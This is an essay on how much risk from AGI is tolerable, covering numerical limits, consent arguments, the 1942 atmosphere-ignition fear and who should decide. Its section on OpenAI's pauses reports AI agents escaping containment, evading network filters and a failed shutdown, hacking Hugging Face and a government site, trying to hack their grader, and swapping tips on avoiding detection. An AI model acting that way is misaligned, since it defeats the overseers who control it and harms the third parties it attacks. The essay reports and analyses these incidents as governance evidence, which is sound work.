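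Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says their main purpose is to be candid about all of that danger, even when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the danger from rivals. Such reports would at least let outsiders see the total danger rising.

### What existing rules say about tolerable risk

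Three public documents guide how AI companies should handle severe risks. Companies can use the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. The table compares these documents with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies in force in late 2025 and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

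| Document | Does it state a tolerable probability of harm? | May benefits offset risk? | Who sets the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No | It has no formula for this | Each company, which must justify it to the EU AI Office |
| SB 53 | No, but it defines a catastrophe | It has no test of benefits | Each company |
| NIST framework | No | Yes, in deciding whether to proceed | Each organisation |
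| OpenAI | No, but it defines severe harm | Its cyber thresholds don't mention benefits | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | No | Yes, in its Risk Reports | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | No | Its cyber threshold doesn't mention benefits | Google DeepMind |

None of the six gives a maximum probability. Stelling and colleagues found the same for all 12 companies they assessed, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some documents define how bad an outcome has to be. Under SB 53, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would therefore be a catastrophe under California law but fall short of OpenAI's definition. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm"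 without defining it, and says that its thresholds for misaligned AI are exploratory and have no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

The EU code comes closest to a numerical limit, though a company can comply without stating a probability. Companies that follow it must decide what makes a risk acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, and explain why they went ahead with a model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they can give their estimates as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or use a label such as "moderate".

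The documents treat benefits even less precisely. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) explains that NIST asks organisations to compare expected benefits with costs before deciding whether to proceed with development. But NIST also advises them to stop when the risk is unacceptable, for example when a catastrophic risk is present, until they can manage it. NIST does not say whether a cure for cancer could make such a risk acceptable. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks, but its policy does not specify how much benefit would justify a given risk. In its 2018 AI principles, which are separate from Google DeepMind's safety framework, Google promised to accept a material risk only where the benefits "substantially outweigh" it. Koessler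 and colleagues call this threshold very vague because it depends entirely on how Google applies it.

In every case the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and almost none of the 12 companies said they had sought outside guidance. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the permitted frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers have to meet it. Some bills in Congress would let the federal government block a release. SB 53 doesn't give California that power, but it does allow fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework. The fines may discourage companies from setting precise limits, since it is easier to prove that a company exceeded a 0.1% risk than an "acceptable" one.

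SB 53 handles marginal risk better than most company policies do. It excludes dangers from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A company can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model adds nothing new.

### The case for numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, so they can either state that level or leave it hidden. A limit set in deaths or dollars applies to the harm people care about, while a test score is only a sign of that harm. Such a limit also lets a company compare different risks. If its safeguards permit a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths from cyberattacks but only a 0.01% chance of 1,000 deaths from biological weapons, it should probably move some of its effort to cybersecurity. Separate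 capability thresholds for hacking and biology would not reveal this difference.

A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong incentive to call the model's estimated risk acceptable. If the company had to name a limit before testing, it would find it harder to raise the limit afterwards. A limit on risk also doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so companies can switch to better or cheaper ones as the technology changes.

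Even so, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, and set risk limits to help choose those thresholds. They consider current risk estimates too unreliable for a numerical limit to decide releases by itself. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They would give the limits more weight as estimates improve, and they want regulators to set them eventually.

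### Numbers that nobody can verify

Critics of numerical limits worry that a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A minister who hears that a system has met a limit of 1 in 10,000 may think somebody has measured its risk, as engineers measure how often a pump fails. It would take about 30,000 safe releases of equally dangerous systems to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is within that limit.

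Companies could also adjust their estimates to meet the limit. In the power company example, the risk was 0.24% and the limit was 0.1%. If the company lowers each of its four guesses by a fifth, to 32%, 16%, 24% and 8%, the risk falls to 0.098% and the model passes. A reviewer would struggle to show that any one of those guesses was unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest asking different people to estimate each step, or having regulators check the results. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but independent experts could still all be wrong in the same direction.

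Capability thresholds have the same difficulty, because whoever decides that a certain level of hacking skill is too dangerous must rely on a belief about how much harm it would cause. Leaving out the number only makes that belief harder to challenge. The objection to using numbers is much stronger when people treat a number as proof of safety than when they just write one down.

British nuclear regulation guards against that mistake. An operator that meets a numerical target still has a duty to reduce risk further, and ONR expects good engineering as well as a low risk estimate. In its 2026 draft, ONR tells operators to make cautious assumptions where they are uncertain, and lets inspectors concentrate on how bad an accident could be when they know little about its likelihood. For the largest releases of radiation, the operator should show that the accident is physically impossible, or that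 it is extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence".

A limit for AGI would need a similar rule about which estimate counts. Suppose a government set the limit for extinction at 1%. The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave figures from 0.25% to 12%. A regulator who used the 0.25% figure would approve an AGI system, but one who wanted confidence that the risk was below the limit would refuse it. With estimates this far apart, the second regulator would refuse any system that experts thought might be powerful enough to cause extinction. The limit would then work like the strong precautionary principle until someone found a better way to measure the risk.

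## Who bears the risk and whether they must agree to it

Whoever sets a limit on the risk from AGI decides how much danger other people will face. Almost none of those people have agreed to it, and one argument holds that this makes it wrong to build AGI whatever the expected benefits. It has three premises:

1. Building AGI exposes everyone alive to a risk of death.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without either their agreement or a justification that each of them could accept.
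3. The companies building AGI have neither.

If all three are true, the companies are acting wrongly even if AGI would save more lives than it endangered.

### Whether everyone is exposed

Even if AGI turns out to be incapable of killing everyone, people may have been wrong to take the risk of building it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, few people would say she made the right decision, because her decision should be judged on the evidence she had at the time. For AGI, even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction, though unreliable, implies 30 million expected deaths.

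*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) proposes judging the seriousness of a risk by how normal the harm would be, as well as by its probability. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as the crash of a well-maintained aircraft would. If Bengio is right that nobody knows how to get smarter-than-human AI to behave as intended, a disaster might need no special explanation, and the risk could be serious even at a low probability.

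Bostrom would reply that superintelligence could raise most people's life expectancy. That gain could help justify the risk but, as with Estlund's surgeon, it doesn't by itself give anyone the right to go ahead.

### Why everyone can't have a veto

Hansson thinks we each have a right not to have our health or property put at risk by others, but that this right must sometimes be overridden. Otherwise any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there or stop the neighbours from heating their houses with coal. If the right could never be overridden, anyone could also veto a ban on AGI, because the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would rest on the threat of military force, which exposes people to a risk of war.

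The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with the obvious solution, which is to let the right lapse when the probability of harm is very small. People who believe in rights usually say that stealing even a penny violates them, and they have no principled way to say how small a harm, or the probability of one, must be before it stops mattering.

Hansson looks instead for the conditions under which one person may expose another to a risk. He tries five, each correcting a fault in the one before.

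| Condition for exposing a person to a risk | Its fault |
|---|---|
| The total benefits outweigh the risk | Some people may gain at her expense |
| She gains more than she risks | It would stop nearly all car traffic |
| She gains more than she risks, or does so from a practice in which several people face the same risk | People can trade only risks of the same kind |
| She gains from society's whole system of risk-taking | The people in the most danger may gain very little |
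| She gains from that system, and the system is fair | Hansson's preliminary answer, which he says needs more detail |

Driving meets the third condition, because people who endanger others by driving also let others endanger them. AGI involves no such exchange, since a developer in California can endanger a Bolivian farmer who has no way to endanger the developer in return. Under the fourth condition, slightly cheaper medicine might be enough to make the risk acceptable. Under the fifth, it would not be enough if the developer's shareholders kept nearly all the gains. On Hansson's view, then, a company could make its system much safer and still have no right to release it because of how it planned to share the gains.

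### A justification each person could accept

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, makes the second premise more exact. Under this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so one person's death outweighs any number of headaches.

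This test is harder to apply to risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on contractualism describes Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city with cars until a careful driver accidentally kills him. In hindsight, Bob would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, but he would probably have accepted the small risk beforehand. If contractualists judge a risk by how it turns out for the unluckiest person, they have to ban driving. Most of them, including Scanlon, now give at least some weight to how the risk looked in advance.

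*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) discusses a case by the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus threatens to kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose it, because officials could truthfully tell every child that they had done what was best for her.

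In Frick's case the children's deaths are independent of one another, whereas an AGI disaster might kill everyone at once. Suppose the second vaccine had a 0.1% chance of killing all one million children and otherwise saved them all. Each child's prospects would be the same as before, so anyone who judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand should find this vaccine equally acceptable.

Judging by results is usually stricter, but here it may be more lenient. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, counts a harm as foreseeable when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. Frick's vaccine will almost certainly kill some child, but the all-or-nothing vaccine has only a 0.1% chance of killing any. Judging by results seems to forbid air travel, yet under this test it might permit risking human extinction. Because contractualists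 of both kinds consider only individual objections, they leave out whatever makes extinction worse than the sum of individual deaths.

Rüger objects that judging in advance makes the answer depend too much on what people don't know. He imagines a villain who will either kill one of 26 hostages or injure the other 25, lowering each one's quality of life from 10 to 9.5. If everyone knows which hostage would die, contractualists save her. If nobody knows, each hostage's expected quality of life is higher if the villain kills one (9.62) than if he injures 25 (9.52), so contractualists who follow Frick let her die. Rüger sees no reason why not knowing who would die should change the answer. With AGI, people already know a good deal about how they would fare. Someone with a fatal illness, for example, knows that she has more to gain than most.

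### The people a delay would harm

In the invented case with three options, suppose a woman will die within a year unless she gets a new treatment, and a successful release would halve her chance of dying. Releasing the system now carries a 4% risk of killing everyone, so it would give her a 0.96 × 50% = 48% chance of surviving the year. If the developer waits two years, she has no chance. A healthy person's only objection to immediate release is that it adds two percentage points to his risk of death. When objections are compared one person at a time, the woman's objection to waiting is by far the strongest, even though waiting would save 98 million expected lives on balance.

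So a rule that seemed to protect people from AGI can also favour an early release. Contractualists face a similar problem in a case by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz. A hidden mine will injure one of a hundred workers unless a person, Z, disarms it, but disarming it would give Z pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia, but each worker has only a 1% chance of suffering it, so each worker's objection is a tenth as strong as Z's. On this reasoning, Z may refuse, although most people would think Z should disarm the mine.

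One reply is that the threat to the woman comes from her illness, not from the developer. Contractualists care about who causes a harm, so they consider torture worse than an equally painful lightning strike. Hansson's right likewise covers only what other people do to us. This reply works for a developer who decides to wait. But a government that bans AGI stops somebody else from helping the woman, so it owes her a justification too.

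### Compensation and representatives

Some people bear a risk and gain nothing from it. The standard example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern technology but lives under a flight path and is hit by falling debris. The philosopher Rahul Kumar thinks a principle that permits flying could still answer Jeb's objection if it required airlines to take proper care and gave anyone they injured a claim to compensation.

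Endörfer argues that people who judge risks only in advance can't explain why Jeb should get full compensation. If fair compensation for a lost arm is $1 million and the chance of losing it is one in a million, fair compensation for the risk is $1. On their view, whoever imposed the risk could pay Jeb $1 beforehand and owe him nothing when the debris takes off his arm, which Endörfer calls callous.

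A developer could compensate people for a lost job or a cyberattack afterward, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so compensation for that risk would have to come in advance. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 2% risk of death is worth $200,000 a person, or $1.6 quadrillion for 8 billion people, which is more than the world produces in a decade. The $10 million figure is based on American incomes. Using a lower figure for poorer countries would reduce the total, but a Bolivian would then receive less than a Californian for the same danger. In practice, the compensation would have to come from AGI itself, as medicines and income that the developer could promise but not guarantee.

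Warning people is another common remedy. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a city that has to remove hazardous waste. The removal will harm anyone who goes near the site but not people who stay indoors. If officials warn everybody, nobody can reasonably object. They may not do the work secretly, even if secrecy would mean fewer injuries, because citizens have reason to reject a rule that lets officials decide what the public is fit to know. A warning about AGI would inform people but not protect them, because they could not avoid the risk by staying indoors.

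That leaves consent through representatives. Legislatures already accept risks on behalf of voters when they permit aviation or nuclear power. But the US Congress represents about 340 million people, roughly 4% of those an American company's AGI might kill.

### Whether anyone has agreed

Lazar and Pascal (2023) write in *AGI and Democracy* that the choice to pursue AGI currently belongs to "a few people at very few companies", and that a board of directors can't represent everyone whose life AGI would change. They want the public to decide whether to build AGI at all and what safeguards to require. They mention human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

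Failing to object amounts to consent only if people understand the choice and have a real chance to refuse. Few citizens of any country have had that chance, even if their elected governments know what the companies are doing and allow it.

Building AGI might be justifiable even though nobody has yet asked for everyone's agreement. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that people who want to build it have to show that the risks are manageable, but that this doesn't mean governments should prohibit it. The consent argument similarly makes a better case for setting conditions on AGI than for banning it permanently. If its second premise demands unanimous agreement, it is too strong, because it would forbid driving. A demand for reasons that each person could accept is plausible, and the companies haven't met it. They could come closer by cutting the risk, sharing the gains widely and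 accepting decisions from a body that represents the people at risk.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

A few scientists have faced a decision like this before. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The heat from that fusion would cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theorists, thought this very unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, still travelled to Michigan to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton, and they concluded they needed more experiments.

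Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Bethe later said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But according to Nautilus, he and Oppenheimer also feared a German bomb and decided to continue.

A fire could spread through the air only if fusion added energy to the heated air faster than radiation carried it away. In 1946, the year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues wrote a secret report which found that the loss was always larger than the gain. But in the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they wrote only that no runaway reaction was "likely".

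Before the test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so scientists could not rule out ignition, according to Wiescher and Langanke. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used a new accelerator to make the measurements and found that fusion was even less likely than Teller's team had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data. Few people outside the project knew about the fear of ignition until Buck published an article in 1959.

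Physicists were the right people to ask whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they got the physics right. Whether to take any remaining risk was a separate question, which a handful of them answered for more than 2 billion people. If they had proved ignition impossible, nobody would have needed to consent. Consent matters for the part of a danger that experts can't rule out, and that part is much larger for AGI. Teller's worry concerned one mechanism that obeyed known laws, and an accelerator could test it without setting off a bomb. AGI could cause a disaster in many ways, and nobody has an equation that compares the forces that would cause one with those that would prevent it.

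The scientists' reason for taking the risk also changed before the first test. They had feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. The war with Japan went on. AI companies similarly say that a rival will build AGI if they don't. That may be true when a project starts but no longer true when the system is ready, so somebody should check it again before the irreversible step.

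Secrecy was easier to justify in wartime. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) points out that the world is no longer on the brink of total war, that technologies such as AI are not weapons, and that companies may do more of the work than governments. These differences make it easier to consult the public about AGI than it was about the bomb.

Even experts disagree about risk, so it matters which of them decide. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that NASA at least had institutions for judging whether a launch was safe, and that AI had none.

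### Why people's stakes differ

Extinction would kill everyone, but people differ in what they would lose by waiting for a safer system. In the hypothetical case where a successful release halves a person's chance of dying, waiting another year improves her chance of survival only if the resulting drop in AI risk is larger than half her yearly risk of death.

| Person | Yearly chance of dying | Yearly fall in AI risk that would justify waiting |
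|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.035 points |
| Average person | 0.78% | 0.39 points |
| Frail older person | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Gravely ill patient | 50% | 25 points |

Two years of safety work cut the risk by an average of one point a year, so the first two people should want to wait and the other two should want the system now. The third year of work cuts it by only 0.3 points, so only the 20-year-old gains by waiting for it.

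Age also affects whether someone should accept the gamble, especially if AGI lengthens lives only modestly. If it adds 20 years, an 80-year-old with nine years left breaks even at a 69% risk of immediate death, and a 20-year-old with 60 years left at 25%. If AGI would let both live another 1,400 years, age hardly matters, because the break-even risks are 99% and 96%.

Bostrom and Jones agree that people with lower incomes have reason to accept more risk. In Jones's model, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and 10% growth, an average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%. The limit rises to 4% for someone who lives on half as much and falls to 0.8% for someone who lives on twice as much. The formula can't be extended to the poorest people, because it gives life no value when a person's consumption falls to a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year. Billions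 of people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living.

The calculation also assumes that the growth reaches them. A worker who loses her job to AGI may face the same danger as everyone else but earn less, so only better medicine or a share of other people's gains could make the risk worthwhile for her. A country without an AI industry can't tax the developers' profits or inspect their laboratories. More than three quarters of the world's people live outside the US and China, and AGI could resemble Jeb's aeroplanes for many of them.

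Even if poor people would accept more risk, that alone wouldn't give others the right to impose it on them. They would accept it because they have so little, and rich countries could improve their lives without endangering anyone, such as by paying for medicines that already exist.

Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier release, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

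This argument depends on who counts as worst-off. If a full life lasts about 70 years and later years add little, the young are worse off than the old because they might not reach 70. The best release date would then be much later. Bostrom rejects that view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that a year matters as much to fairness at 85 as at 15.

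Governments have shifted risk between generations before. *So severe and close restraint* describes the Covid restrictions of spring 2020 as a massive redistribution of risk from the old to the young. Delaying AGI would instead shift risk from the young to the old, because the young would get a safer system but more old people would die before it arrived.

### Giving everyone affected a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. It explains why a town shouldn't build a polluting factory on its border without consulting the town next door. The principle is usually hard to apply, because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore cover everyone a decision might affect, which could give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.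 Many people see that as a reason to reject the principle. Giving everyone a vote is much less absurd for AGI, because extinction would affect everyone.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have argued that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, rather than equal. Suppose 100 people vote on whether to release the system in the invented case now or in two years. Ten are gravely ill, and immediate release would raise each one's chance of survival by 48 percentage points. It would lower everyone else's by about two points. Waiting wins by 90 to 10 if votes are equal, but immediate release wins by 480 to 180 if each vote is weighted by the percentage points that voter would gain or lose. If only one of the hundred were ill, waiting would win under both rules.

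Weighted voting protects a minority with a great deal to lose. But if everyone votes in their own interest and the weights are exactly right, the option with the highest total expected benefit always wins. That is the same result as adding up gains and losses across people, the method contractualists reject and the consent argument was meant to replace.

Weighting votes by stakes would also require somebody to measure the stakes. If they were measured in money, the owners of AI companies would get the most votes, so the measure would have to be years or quality of life. But how many extra years AGI would bring is one of the things people disagree about most. Equal votes avoid that dispute, and they are easier to defend when every voter's life is at risk. Groups with unusual stakes, such as patients and displaced workers, could have guaranteed seats in the discussion instead of extra votes.

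### People not yet born

Future people can't consent, and it is unclear whether they could object to extinction. If AGI killed everyone, they would never exist, so the decision would not have wronged them. They would have a much clearer objection if humanity survived under the permanent control of an AI system or a dictator. Even then, the arrival of AGI would have changed who met and had children, so most of these people would owe their existence to the decision they were objecting to. For future people, the consent argument is therefore weakest against extinction, which is the greatest loss on the impersonal view. The case for protecting future generations has to rest on the value of their lives, or on the wish of people alive now that humanity should continue.

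Giving future people votes would be unworkable. Representatives of the roughly 80 billion people who might be born over the next 600 years would outvote everyone alive by ten to one. They would also be accountable to nobody, since the people they represented could never remove them.

Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews how they consider the long term, but can't veto their decisions. A similar office for AGI could publish its own estimate of the risk to later generations, require developers to respond to it, and perhaps delay an irreversible release for a fixed period. The limit would matter because an office that represented only future generations would have little reason to consider patients who died during the delay.

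## Companies, governments and international bodies as deciders

Nobody can get the individual consent of 8 billion people, so some smaller group will decide about AGI for them. At present, a handful of companies make most of the decisions. National governments and international organisations could take over some of these decisions, and experts or even AI systems could advise the deciders or replace them.

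### Four tests

A decider needs to understand AI systems well enough to judge their benefits and dangers, and it needs the power to carry out its decisions. Its incentives matter too, because a body that profits from every release and bears little of the harm will tend to release too much. It should also be accountable to the people affected, who need some way to question its decisions and replace it if it decides badly.

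| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Knows its own systems best | Gains money and a lead over rivals by going ahead | Mainly to its owners | Can stop only its own work |
| National government | Relies on what companies disclose and evaluators find | Wants growth and military strength, but fears blame for a disaster | To its own voters, if it holds fair elections | Can stop developers on its territory |
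| International body | Relies on what member states share | Earns nothing from a release | To governments, and only through them to people | Can do only what its members will enforce |

A candidate can do well on one test and fail another completely. The executive in the earlier example who correctly released a life-saving system had knowledge and power but no accountability. A world assembly in which everyone had an equal vote would have accountability but no power if developers could ignore it.

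### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

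OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might have reached "Critical", the higher hacking level in the company's safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause covered only some training. The largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, stayed on hold afterwards, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that by 11 September Astra was on sale, and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

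A second escape led to a broader pause. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and used it to send a research question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had checked its repairs. It resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

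These pauses show that a company will sometimes give up progress when it sees a danger. But they were short, and OpenAI alone chose what to suspend and when to start again. In September the company decided to stop its own model but could not do so promptly, although power over its own systems is the test a company should do best on.

Outsiders had little chance to judge for themselves. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the Australian authorities heard about it only in September. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also kept quiet about an episode that researchers discovered, in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the wiki to swap tips on avoiding detection.

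OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since proposed a stricter procedure, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that nuclear operators write. Writing one would force a company to explain why it thinks a run is safe, but it would make the company accountable only if someone outside could read the argument and reject it.

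### The calls of 12 September

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had already written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

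In the same week, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which a group of agents went after targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei proposed three steps:

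1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Berkowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised similar access. Elon Musk also endorsed the call.

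The evaluators address a weakness in company decisions. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Nolan reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Outsiders therefore learn more, but an evaluator who finds a system too dangerous can only say so and has no power to stop it.

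Critics accused Amodei of self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The essay gives this charge some support, because Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies that are behind might reply that if everyone slows down together, the leaders stay in front.

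The charge became more serious in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) thinks the draft is much weaker than a bill already before Congress and arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under current law.

Amodei's warning deserves attention no matter who gains from it, because a motive doesn't show that a warning is false. Self-interest is a better reason to distrust the remedy a company proposes. A company that is sincere about the danger can still prefer the rules that burden it least, so its proposals are most credible when they restrict the company itself and let outsiders check on it. The embedded evaluators meet that standard, but by Hashim's account the leaked bill does not.

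### Why a company can't slow down alone

Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year. If one slows down alone, it loses $6 billion of business to the other. If both slow down, each loses only $1 billion. Each company's slowdown also makes the world safer, which is worth $2 billion to each of the two companies. The table shows what each choice is worth to the first company.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
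|---|---|---|
| First company slows down | $13 billion | $6 billion |
| First company races | $18 billion | $10 billion |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with $10 billion each, although both would prefer the $13 billion they would each get if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when nobody is reckless, since both companies in the example value safety.

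A promise to slow down would not help, because each company would gain by breaking it. A fine of more than $5 billion for racing would help, because it would make racing the worse choice whatever the rival did. That threshold is 5,000 times the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53. A law that stopped both companies from racing would have the same effect.

Companies may not be legally free to make such an agreement. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and Amodei concedes that some useful coordination is legally difficult without government support. According to TechSpot, the September calls have helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A judge could reasonably be suspicious, since a cartel that wanted to keep prices high would also describe its agreement as responsible.

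Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety through a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators on the day Anthropic did so is a plausible example.

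This should work best for practices that are visible and require fairly little sacrifice. Giving up months of a lead is hard to see and a large sacrifice, and a company that falls far behind has fewer recruits to send the message. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for the company in front, but that being in front speeds up everyone else. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Even if that promise is sincere, Anthropic itself would judge whether AI could be built safely.

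### The case for a government veto

A government can change the incentives for every developer on its territory at once. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the US should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

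Amodei had previously asked only for transparency laws, which make companies disclose their tests and report incidents, on the grounds that nobody yet knew which rules would be useful. Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy suggested that requirements of little importance could take up 95% of the effort while the policy left out some of the largest dangers. A company can revise such a policy in weeks, but Congress can take years to amend a law. Waiting is also risky, because a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is easy to control, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to control. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify binding rules.

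Other groups reached the same conclusion but trust the companies less. On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI, 2026). The coalition called for the government, rather than AI companies, to set mandatory safety standards, for compulsory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further.

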